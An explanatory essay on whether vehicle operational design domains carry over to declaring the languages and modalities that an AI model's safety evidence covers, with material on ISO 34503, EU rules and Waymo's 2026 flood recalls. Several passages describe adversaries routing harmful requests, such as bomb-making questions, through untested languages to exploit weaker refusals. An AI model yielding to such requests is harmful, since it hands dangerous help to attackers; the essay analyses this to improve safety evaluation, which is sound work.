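# Where the vehicle operational design domain analogy breaks down for language and modality scope in AI

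## Operational design domains, safety cases and declared scope

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers have designed a self-driving system to handle, such as particular types of road, weather, times of day and traffic. The vehicle drives itself within those conditions and must hand over to a person or stop when it leaves them. Manufacturers and regulators also use the ODD to define which conditions the evidence for a vehicle's safety covers. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has proposed using ODDs for artificial intelligence, where developers would state the conditions in which their safety evidence applies.

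For an AI model that answers requests from the public, two of those conditions are the language of the request and its channel, such as typed text, a photograph or a voice recording. A developer may have tested a model's refusals thoroughly in English text but hardly at all in spoken Amharic. How well the vehicle concept applies to such a gap depends on what the concept includes in practice, which is more complicated than the usual one-line definition.

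### Writing the domain down

That definition comes from J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) quotes it as defining an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The examples given, which are explicitly not exhaustive, are environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

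A hypothetical robotaxi company lets its cars drive with nobody at the wheel only on city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less (road type), inside one mapped district (area), in dry weather or light rain (weather), by daylight or under working street lamps (light), and among cars, cyclists and pedestrians but not trams (traffic). All of these conditions must hold at once, so either trams or snow alone would put a street outside the domain.

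In *Defining the operating environment*, a University of York guide, Hawkins identifies two sources of such limits. The sensors and their software can fail to perceive the surroundings correctly, as when low sun shines into a camera. Or the car can perceive them correctly but be unable to act reliably, because water or ice has lengthened its stopping distance.

Shakeri, an engineer at the German Aerospace Center, puts the idea into set notation. Each relevant feature of the surroundings becomes an attribute $A_i$ with a set of possible values $\mathcal{D}_i$. Road type might take the values motorway, regional and rural; the presence of a pedestrian is either true or false. All possible combinations of values make up the operational domain:

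$$OD = \mathcal{D}_1 \times \mathcal{D}_2 \times \dots \times \mathcal{D}_n$$

An ODD specification is then a finite list of statements $S_1, \dots, S_k$, each of which compares one attribute with a value (rainfall below 2 mm per hour, say). The ODD itself is the part of the operational domain in which every statement is true:

$$ODD = \{x \in OD : S_1(x) \wedge S_2(x) \wedge \dots \wedge S_k(x)\}$$

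The attributes of an operational design domain vary with time as well as place, so a parked car can leave its domain if it starts to snow.

The notation also treats any attribute that no statement mentions as unrestricted, so if the robotaxi company forgets about wind, its specification permits driving in a hurricane. Hawkins warns that conditions missing from the ODD may escape the whole safety assurance process and later turn up as hazards that nobody anticipated. Loose wording also causes problems. Shakeri's example is a system that drives at up to 60 km/h on motorways where pedestrians are prohibited, but the formal version requires that no pedestrians be present. If someone walks along the hard shoulder, the motorway still fits the original wording but no longer meets the formal condition.

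ISO 34503, the ISO (2023) standard for specifying ODDs, provides a common vocabulary for such statements. It sorts attributes into scenery (zones, lanes, junctions, signs, road surface), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4 of the SAE scale. A level 3 system may ask a human to take over, while a level 4 system has to manage without one inside its domain. For level 5, ISO treats the ODD as unlimited. Shakeri objects that the standard classifies the operational domain rather than the ODD, because an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors. So one car can be inside its ODD while another, on the same street in the same rain, is outside its own.

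The robotaxi company can choose its ODD but not the city's weather, so ISO separates the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions of the place where the system will work, and from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around the vehicle at this moment. If the city gets snow ten days a year, snow belongs to the target domain whether or not the company has designed for it. ISO is somewhat inconsistent about whether the ODD or the target domain is larger. It states in one passage that the target domain will often contain the ODD, and in another that the ODD can generally be expected to contain the target domain, which makes sense if a city treats the target domain as a requirement that any supplier must meet. The standard is clear that no real ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence that a place can produce, so the system needs a fallback for when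 it is outside its ODD.

### What European law requires at the boundary

EU law covers how a vehicle should monitor its own conditions, which ISO 34503 leaves out. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the official check on a vehicle model, for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking. The regulation makes the ODD part of the definition of an automated driving system, which is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task (steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres) on a sustained basis in a specific ODD.

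Under Section 3 of the regulation's Annex II, which covers the edge of the domain, the manufacturer establishes the conditions and their boundaries. The Commission sets neither a minimum size for the domain nor a maximum rainfall, so a manufacturer may ask for approval of a system that drives only in dry weather on one bus route. The remaining duties concern how the driving system must handle the conditions the manufacturer has set.

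The system has to recognise its operating conditions and where their boundaries lie. Before a trip, it must check whether the conditions for activation hold, so the invented robotaxi should not leave its depot in a snowstorm. During the trip, it must detect when any condition fails, and respond. A single failure puts the vehicle outside its domain, so clear lane markings and good street lighting do not make up for fog. The system must also anticipate exits, which is easy for nightfall or the edge of a map and much harder for a cloudburst. On reaching the boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any on-board or remote operator.

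The European Commission names seven conditions that the system has to recognise:

- precipitation (rain and snow)
- time of day
- light intensity, including when lighting devices are on
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category, for example the number of lanes and whether they are separate
- geographical area, where applicable

The regulation's list allows for conditions beyond those it names. It omits traffic, although the regulation's definition of an ODD includes traffic characteristics. If a robotaxi is not allowed to share a street with trams, its duty to notice a tram line comes from the general rule about ODD conditions, not from the list.

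The manoeuvre at the boundary ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared unless a severe failure has occurred. From 50 km/h, braking at that limit takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle must signal its actions to passengers and other road users, for instance with hazard lights. It may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause is gone.

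The March 2026 revision left these rules unchanged. The amending act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), rewrites three definitions, but not those of the ODD or the minimal risk condition. It also widens the valet-parking category and adds a technical annex for it. Under that annex, if a self-parking car appears to have left its domain because of a brief positioning error, it may carry on as soon as it confirms that it is still inside, without going into a minimal risk condition. The Commission has therefore allowed for a difference between the boundary the system measures and the one the manufacturer drew, even in a car park at no more than 30 km/h.

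In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching texts. Regulation 185 is for parties to a 1958 agreement on recognising each other's approvals, and the other text is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States can take up through their own law. Both add a compulsory safety case and, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports, audited safety management and monitoring after deployment. Regulation 185 also requires a manufacturer's test plans to explain how its scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", as quoted in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object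 within six months, by late January 2027.

### How a safety case depends on the domain

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists its parts as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For a vehicle, the stated conditions are the ODD, so every claim includes it. The invented robotaxi company would argue only that its cars carry passengers without unreasonable risk on these streets, in this weather and at these hours.

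According to Hawkins, a manufacturer making such a claim must show that the vehicle drives safely while the conditions hold, detects when they stop holding, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by entering a minimal risk condition. Safe driving has to be tested within the ODD. Under ISO's procedure, developers generate test scenarios from the ODD, then compare the finished set with the ODD to find what it has missed. Detection and safe stopping have to be tested at the edge of the ODD and beyond it. ISO also recommends out-of-domain scenarios to check against misuse of the system in situations its designers never planned for.

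A good safety case will therefore include limited evidence from outside the domain, such as evidence that the robotaxi refuses to start in snow or pulls over when snow begins. This evidence can't show that the robotaxi drives well in snow, and the company doesn't claim that it does.

A crash rate from a sample of a million kilometres of dry daytime driving is an estimate only for dry daytime driving. Snow lengthens braking distances and hides lane markings, so the rate in snow might be ten times as high, or about the same if the car slows down enough. We can't determine which from the dry-weather data. A vehicle outside its operational design domain may still be safe, but data from inside the domain are not grounds for saying so.

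HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering firm, argues in its report on the safety and security of automated vehicles that tests solely in Greenwich and Coventry could not justify approving a vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes. The firm wants a significant proportion of full-system testing to take place on the actual route, possibly supplemented by tests on a simulated copy. Yet a street in Milton Keynes might match one in Greenwich on every attribute in the ODD specification, and the two would then be interchangeable if the specification were read literally. HORIBA MIRA's position makes sense only if the list of attributes omits something that matters, which is more or less what ISO concedes about every practical ODD.

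European law also limits its measure of unreasonable risk to the operational design domain. The European Commission defines risk as unreasonable when its overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within that domain.

When a manufacturer's evidence falls short, Hawkins' answer is to restrict the domain further. A company that cannot demonstrate safe driving in heavy rain removes heavy rain from the ODD, and the safety argument then holds for what remains. Testing costs also encourage a narrower ODD. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade body of the American car industry, told the US regulator that a loosely defined ODD adds to the manufacturer's own validation burden, and that manufacturers therefore have a strong incentive to be precise. Manufacturers also have a competing incentive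 to define the ODD generously, since a taxi that stops for rain loses fares. Restricting the ODD is a legitimate remedy because it also restricts the conditions in which the cars drive, so if a company excludes heavy rain, its cars stop when heavy rain begins.

### The corresponding terms for AI models

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that handles many kinds of task. It might answer a medical question, write software and describe a photograph, and its users largely decide what to send it. A *modality* is the kind of input a model receives, such as text, image, audio or video. A photograph of a handwritten letter and a typed copy contain the same words, but one is an image and the other is text. The model processes them differently at first, even if it ends up interpreting them the same way.

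Developers try to prevent harmful use with *safeguards*. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Input and output classifiers, often separate models, screen what users send and what the model produces. Developers also monitor for signs of abuse across many exchanges. Testers measure how well the safeguards work by sending harmful requests and calculating the share with which the system complies, which is its *failure rate*. This rate applies only to the language and modality of the test requests, just as a vehicle's crash rate applies only to the weather in which it was measured, and a safety case for the model is restricted in the same way.

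The *declared scope* of a model is the set of languages and modalities that its developer says are supported or covered by its safety evidence. These can differ, because a developer can call a language supported when the model writes it well and the company has customers who speak it, without having tested refusals in it. If a developer lists thirty supported languages but has measured failure rates in only eight, the scope on its product page would be thirty languages. Its safety case could use only the eight, unless the developer had some further argument that results carry over from one language to another. A developer that calls a model safe without naming any languages is claiming that it is safe everywhere, as a level 5 ODD would.

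The *range of competence* is every language, script, code and modality whose content the model can understand and act on, declared or not. It results from training, unlike the declared scope, which the developer writes, and there may be no full list of it. The model in the example might also read a thirty-first language that was common in its training text, Hindi typed in Latin letters, or messages in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its developer may not have set out to teach it any of these.

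Most of this fits ISO's vocabulary fairly well. The declared scope corresponds to the ODD, the conditions a vehicle is designed for. The languages and modalities that a service's users actually send correspond to the target operational domain, the conditions of the place where the vehicle will work. The message that has just arrived corresponds to the current operational domain, the conditions around the vehicle now. ISO has no term for the range of competence, which for a vehicle would be the conditions it could cope with, well or badly, if it kept driving. That omission matters little on the road as long as the vehicle stops at the boundary of its ODD. A model, however, will normally try to answer a request in a language outside its declared scope unless its developer has built something to prevent that.

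## The argument for carrying the concept over to AI

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed that developers and auditors define an ODD for AI systems of all kinds, including general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf wrote that ODDs had worked well for self-driving vehicles, but that nobody had extended them beyond automotive attributes such as roads and weather.

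### Why Khlaaf wants an operating envelope

Khlaaf argues that most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which people will use it. A general-purpose model might draft a contract, advise a patient or write an advertisement, and each use can cause different harms. She calls evaluating such a model's risk "intractable" without an operating envelope, because the model has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, to assess.

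Conventional methods for checking software depend on being able to predict what it will do from its design. But Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines only how it learns, not what it learns. Evidence about the model's behaviour therefore has to come mainly from observing it, which testers can do only in particular conditions.

Khlaaf compares this with aircraft *type certification*, in which a regulator approves one design against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator has a standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain, so she considers it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first test a general model on every conceivable task. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. A hospital using a model to summarise patient notes would need its own assessment, even if a marketing agency had already assessed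 the same model for writing slogans.

The comparison is a good argument against declaring a model safe for every use, but a weaker guide to keeping the model within its approved use. A certified airliner's physical design limits what an airline can use it for, but a user can seek medical advice from a model approved for writing slogans just by typing a different question.

### Language and input channels in her taxonomy

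Khlaaf's version of the ODD has five categories, each with a list of entries that assessors can extend.

| Category | What it covers | Some of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application/Domain | The field in which people use the system | Human health, law, finance, journalism |
| Users/Agents | People who build, use or supervise the system, or whose data it involves | End users, data labellers, data subjects |
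| Vector | The parts of the system through which a hazard or an attack can arise or spread | Sensors, training data, input data, source code, interfaces |
| Protected Characteristics | Attributes of people whom the system may harm unequally | Age, disability, language, race, religion |
| Assets | Things the organisation has to protect | Data, computing resources, staff, money |

Assessors pick an application, look for hazards and fill in an entry under every category for each one they find. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. The application is human health, the affected user is an end user, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race and the asset is data. The classifier could miss a cancer on non-white skin. Her template rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable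 occurrence. Assessors would then propose mitigations and recalculate the ratings until no undesirable risk remains, although Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods.

Language appears in this scheme only as a protected characteristic of people, such as a patient who receives worse medical advice because she writes in Amharic. The scheme therefore misses the case where an English speaker uses a translator to request bomb-making instructions in Amharic because the model's refusals are weaker in that language, since the bomb's victims may speak any language.

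Khlaaf's baseline list has no separate entry for modality or for the language of a request. It puts input data and interfaces under "Vector", which Khlaaf also describes as the attack surface, so a microphone or an image upload counts as a route by which problems can enter or spread. An assessor could add "language of the request" and "modality" as conditions that limit the evidence, and Khlaaf encourages such additions.

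Her categories also serve a different purpose from the attributes in a vehicle's ODD. The invented robotaxi company's specification permits light rain and excludes snow, and the car can compare these limits with the current weather. In Khlaaf's taxonomy, "language" is a heading under which assessors look for hazards. It has no list of permitted languages, and completing a row in a hazard table does not make a model do anything when it receives a request in Amharic. Khlaaf notes that ODDs are meant for a system's whole life cycle, but she confines her paper to risk assessment. In the vehicle concept, the system also detects when it has left its domain and stops. Applying that part to AI requires a separate argument.

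### Safety and security

Khlaaf also insists on distinguishing safety from security, which AI developers often conflate. *Safety* means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, such as people, property or the natural environment. A car that fails to see a pedestrian has a safety problem. *Security* means preventing the surroundings, often hostile people, from harming the system, such as a thief unlocking a car by radio.

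Khlaaf objects to using security tools, such as bug bounties and threat scores, to look for harms that a model may cause. She also thinks that AI companies misuse the term *red teaming*. In cybersecurity it means a staged attack that tests how well an organisation detects and resists intruders. AI companies use it for probing a model for harmful outputs, which she considers closer to boundary or stress testing. She accepts, however, that a threat can be a type of hazard and that a safety assessment can include threat modelling.

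The translated bomb request belongs to both fields because an *adversary* (a person or program that chooses inputs to make the safeguards fail) has manipulated the model, and the harm falls on people outside it. Suppose a developer sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests in Amharic and counts how often it complies. This is boundary testing in Khlaaf's terms. It gives a failure rate for those requests, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards hold up against someone who tries ten languages and keeps whichever one works.

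### Design domains for single components in aviation

European aviation guidance applies ODDs to components much smaller than a general-purpose model. A non-binding concept paper published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in March 2024 defines an *operational domain* for the whole AI-based system and a more detailed ODD for each component that contains a machine-learning model. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) warns that the car industry uses these terms differently. What carmakers call an ODD is roughly EASA's operational domain, while EASA's ODD also governs the data that developers collect.

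A landing aid that finds the runway with a camera might have an operational domain limited to certain airports, daylight and a minimum visibility. The ODD of its image-recognition component would add properties of the image, and EASA's examples include brightness, contrast and blur caused by vibration. The component's permitted ranges may be narrower than those of the whole system. Occasionally they are wider, because training on a wider range can improve the model.

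Developers then use the ODD to decide which data they need for training and testing. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this data-centric approach with the scenario-based one used for road vehicles. EASA also wants developers to specify how the component will monitor its ODD and detect inputs unlike the data it learned from. Its guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval.

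EASA says data sets should reflect the diversity of end users where this matters for the system, and gives accents in language-processing applications as an example. A developer who had recorded only British pilots would lack evidence that a cockpit voice system works for Greek pilots. This comes closer than Khlaaf's taxonomy to treating language as a condition on which the evidence depends.

The agency still holds this view. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests asking applicants where the boundaries of that domain are and what the system should not be used for. Binding rules are still some way off. EASA proposed a first set in November 2025 but had not answered the public comments as of September 2026, according to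 AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of EASA's draft third concept paper, reports that the draft also includes large language models, under strict limits on how critical their function may be. According to the post, the draft covers systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Aviation therefore offers a precedent for giving an ODD to a language model with one defined job in a cockpit or control tower, but much less support for giving one to a public chatbot that will attempt almost any task.

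### The analogy as five premises

Neither Khlaaf nor EASA sets out the analogy as a formal argument, so the list below is a reconstruction. It gives the conditions that must hold for evidence from inside a declared domain to show that a system is acceptably safe once people are using it.

1. Developers can list the relevant conditions and give them usable boundaries.
2. The system can tell when those conditions no longer hold.
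3. Nobody picks the conditions in order to make the system fail.
4. Outside the domain, the system does not carry on with full ability and less protection.
5. There is a safe way for the system to stop.

Work on vehicles states some of this explicitly. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) lists the same duties as Hawkins: a vehicle must drive safely within the domain, detect the domain's edge and reach a safe state beyond it. Work on vehicles usually leaves the premises about adversaries and undiminished ability unstated, probably because road engineers seldom have reason to doubt them.

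**Usable boundaries** make clear which conditions a safety claim covers. If the robotaxi company can't say how much rain counts as light, nobody can check whether a test took place in light rain. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives a clear example of a language model that reads a description of coin flips and keeps track of them. Its ODD consists of texts with at most two flips, so a text with three is out of domain.

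Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider it extremely challenging to define an ODD even for safety-critical systems, and report that the description is often incomplete. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a safety argument based on a domain requires that the domain include every safety-relevant attribute. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD covers every attribute, so vehicles meet this requirement only approximately.

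Detection is how a company can tell whether a system is being used within its written domain. A company may have excellent evidence about dry roads, but if its cars can't recognise snow, it doesn't know how much of their driving that evidence covers.

A safety case can use averages when there is no adversary. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates how much an average depends on the mix of conditions, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester whose thousand photographs include 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with 900 dogs and 100 cats will measure 86%. For Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the right figure is 90.7%. Each figure is correct for its own mix, so the tests have to match the mix that the system will meet. An adversary could lower the accuracy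 to 85% by sending only dogs.

The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. Let $f_{\text{in}}$ be a model's failure rate in the languages its developer has tested, $f_{\text{out}}$ the rate in all other languages, and $q$ the share of harmful requests that arrive in those other languages. The overall failure rate is

$$F = (1-q)\,f_{\text{in}} + q\,f_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model fails on 1% of requests in tested languages ($f_{\text{in}}$) and 40% of requests in untested languages ($f_{\text{out}}$), and that 5% of requests are in untested languages ($q$). The overall failure rate is then about 3%, and roughly two-thirds of the failures occur in untested languages. If $q$ depended only on which languages people speak, a developer could estimate it and argue that 3% is tolerable. But an adversary who knows about the weakness can send every request in an untested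 language, so for that adversary's requests $q$ is 1 and the failure rate is 40%.

**A loss of ability outside the domain** would limit the damage in that case. A model that understands no Amharic can't explain in Amharic how to build a bomb, so $f_{\text{out}}$ would be close to zero for Amharic even without safeguards. The developer could then reasonably leave Amharic out of the safety tests. But if the model understands Amharic well and only its refusals are weaker, Amharic is where evidence is most needed. The robotaxi company can also leave driving in snow untested, but that is because its cars don't keep driving when it snows.

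**A safe stop** gives the system something to do once it has detected the boundary. If a model recognised and declined every request in an untested language, $f_{\text{out}}$ would fall to zero. If it missed one such request in ten, and the safeguards failed on 40% of those as before, an adversary would succeed 4% of the time, four times the rate the developer measured. For a car, stopping means coming to a standstill in the safest available place, as EU law requires. An aircraft can't do that in mid-air, so detecting that it has left its domain helps only if it also has a safe way to keep flying, such as a pilot who takes over.

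### Saying where the evidence comes from

An ODD keeps much of its value even if several of these premises fail for AI. A stated domain supports the conclusion that the whole system is acceptably safe in use only if all five premises hold. The more modest conclusion, that test results apply to conditions like those of the tests, requires developers to describe their test conditions clearly, but it doesn't require the model to recognise Amharic or to stop.

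The best argument for the analogy is that stating the scope of a safety claim lets other people judge whether it applies to them. A developer who announces that a model complies with only 1% of harmful requests measured that rate in particular languages and channels, even if the announcement doesn't name them. If the developer adds "typed text in eight languages", a hospital in Addis Ababa can see that the figure doesn't cover spoken Amharic, and can ask for results or run its own tests. A regulator can compare the eight languages with those that people actually use. Comparisons between developers also become fairer, since a 1% failure rate in English alone may be a worse result than 3% across twenty languages.

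Carrying the concept over would also take developers very little work, because they already know what they tested. Some already publish lists of supported languages, as Meta does for its Llama 4 models, and could mark the ones they tested.

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution* makes the bolder claim that every piece of software has an ODD "based on its design", whether or not anybody has written it down. For language models, this conflates a model's range of competence with the languages its developer designed or tested it for, and the first doesn't tell us the second. Test sets are a safer basis for the argument, because every test set covers some conditions and omits others, and its makers can say which.

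### Objections to domains for general-purpose models

Critics doubt that this discipline can survive in general-purpose AI. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that building older, narrow tools forced organisations to consider safety. By contrast, a police force can start using a general-purpose model without characterising or measuring the task, so any attention to safety becomes optional and comes after deployment. Evidence about predictive policing built up because each task had clear limits, and the paper finds nothing comparable for general-purpose models. It argues that better design is unlikely to restore the old conditions, because generality, easy access and low cost define the technology.

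This is a serious objection to Khlaaf's hope that deployers will define a domain for each use, and it seems right about incentives. But nothing technical prevents a police force from writing down what it will use a model for and in which languages, and a law or procurement contract could require it to. The objection is therefore stronger against voluntary domains than against compulsory ones.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. It argues that a model can't be safe in isolation, only as part of a wider system of people and organisations, and that more general systems enter more complex domains with hazards of their own. It concludes that a simpler model may be the logical choice in many safety-critical settings. This is sound advice for a cockpit and fits EASA's practice of defining a domain for the whole system as well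 as for the component, but it is less helpful for a chatbot that the public already uses for all kinds of tasks.

A third difficulty is that restricting a model to one application or language does little to prevent some kinds of harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use such as a vehicle's ODD, from the "upstream" safety of frontier models. Upstream work typically considers dangers beyond any specific application, such as a model that evades human control or explains how to make bombs. Bomb instructions are just as useful to a bomber if they come from a bank's customer-service assistant, and anyone who obtains them in Amharic can have them translated.

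These objections are mostly about the range of tasks, and language and modality differ from tasks in two ways. Narrowing the task doesn't limit the languages or modalities that users bring to it. A bank can restrict its assistant to questions about accounts and still receive a message in Amharic or a photograph of a handwritten note. But languages and modalities also look much easier to list. Nobody could write down every task that people might give a general-purpose model, while languages have names and there are only a few modalities.

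## Drawing the boundary and sensing when it is crossed

Naming languages and modalities is only a start, because a system must also detect which side of a boundary it is on. This is difficult even for vehicles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had repeated trouble in 2026 with water on the street, a familiar driving condition.

### Waymo's cars in floodwater

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood then swept it into Salado Creek, as the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after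 floodwater incidents* reported. Nobody was hurt.

Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The stated defect is that on higher-speed roads a car may slow down but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. Waymo owns all the cars, so it could change how they operated without calling them in to a garage. On the day of the accident it had already narrowed what the filing calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and new maps to keep cars away from conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. A final remedy was still in development. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), notes that every affected vehicle had received the interim update by 20 April.

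On 20 May, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta during a storm and got stuck. The company uses National Weather Service alerts to plan its operations, but according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the car reached the water before the agency issued any alert about possible flash flooding. Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without rides since April.

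The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* presents this as the failure of a software patch less than two weeks old. The regulator's documents instead describe a restriction on where and when the cars could drive, which had been in force for a month. Nothing in them suggests that Waymo had yet changed how a car responds to water. If it had not, a car that met a flood somewhere the new limits still allowed could repeat the San Antonio car's mistake.

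### An exit from the domain or a failure inside it

Waymo's filing doesn't use the term ODD, but an "approved scope of operation" is close to one. Whether the San Antonio car had left that scope is debatable.

The accident can be read as a failure inside the domain, because Waymo had approved both the road and the weather. The company told reporters that its cars can navigate heavy rain, and it excluded the riskier conditions only after the accident. On this reading, a flooded lane is a hazard that a car may meet within its domain, like a fallen tree, and this car handled it badly. Shakeri's notation would also put the flood inside the domain if Waymo's specification limited rainfall but didn't mention standing water. The European list of conditions that a vehicle must recognise doesn't include standing water.

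Nobody designed the car to ford a river, so it arguably left its operational design domain at the water's edge, detected the change and kept driving anyway.

The first reading fits the filing better. Waymo excluded "additional operating conditions" in which floods are likely, and this implies that those conditions had been inside the operational design domain. Even if the flood counted as an exit from the domain, a safety case would still fail, because the car would have failed to stop at the boundary.

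Three separate faults can put a car into deep water, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

The first is failing to sense the condition. In Atlanta, the official alerts gave Waymo no warning, but public accounts do not establish whether the car's sensors detected the water. Waymo's recall over motorway construction zones is a clearer case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs they had not recognised, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April.

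In San Antonio, the car's detector worked, but the car did not respond because it had no rule that made it stop. A better detector would therefore have made no difference.

A badly drawn boundary was also to blame, because until 20 April the approved scope included places and weather where flooding was foreseeable. Waymo had some warning. GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that high water had caught another Waymo in the city about two weeks earlier, and cars with passengers had got stuck in floods in Phoenix the previous September.

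Real incidents can combine these faults. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into motorway lanes with active construction. The company attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so the fault may have been in response, sensing, or both. In November, days after California barred its cars from motorways, Waymo issued two more recalls, over closed motorway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Several more of its cars stalled that month when San Francisco's streets flooded (Slashdot, 2026, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*).

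Waymo uses forecasts, official alerts and live weather data as well as its cars' sensors, so it can keep a whole fleet off a road before any car reaches the water. But an alert covers a wide area and its timing depends on forecasters, whereas a flood may fill one dip in one street. The same downpour can also drain away on one road and collect on the next, so a boundary set at a precise amount of rainfall can still be a poor measure of flooding.

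### Rain has a unit and languages don't

For an AI model, a *scope gate* would do this job by deciding whether an input lies inside the declared scope before the model acts on it. It can fail in the same ways as Waymo's system. A gate might mistake romanised Russian for another language, or correctly label a message as Amharic and let the model answer anyway. It might also work perfectly but enforce a declared scope that is too broad, such as one that lists "Arabic" when the developer tested only the formal written variety.

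Vague boundaries are harder to avoid for languages than for weather, although vehicle makers draw them too. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum read the published limits of ten driver-assistance systems from comma.ai, General Motors and Tesla. General Motors excludes "rain" and comma.ai excludes "heavy rain", while Tesla excludes one or the other depending on the feature. These descriptions share no common measure, so one company's rain may be another's heavy rain.

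The researchers then took 500 images from each of two driving datasets that comma.ai had released and checked them against the company's stated domain. They found that 46% of the first sample and 42% of the second fell outside it. Those figures overstate the share in the full datasets, because the researchers chose half of each sample from images on which different versions of the steering software disagreed sharply. Even among the images with sharp disagreement, 31% in one sample and 26% in the other were inside the domain. The researchers also had to agree on rules for phrases such as "sharp curve", and one photograph of a hiking trail met every written condition, although comma.ai almost certainly did not intend to include such trails.

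A company can remove most of this vagueness. Rainfall can be measured in millimetres per hour and a curve by its radius, so comma.ai could publish a limit for each, and anyone with the right instruments could check whether it had been exceeded. The limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would get the same answer.

No such number separates one language from another. Czech and Slovak are separate languages, but *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem") is a correct sentence in both. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected 655 sentences that are valid in both languages and ran them through four widely used identification tools, each of which always returns exactly one label. OpenLID labelled 91% of the sentences Czech, while fastText labelled 62% of them Slovak. Neither tool was wrong about any particular sentence. But if a developer's declared scope included Czech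 and excluded Slovak, the choice of tool would largely determine which of these sentences were accepted.

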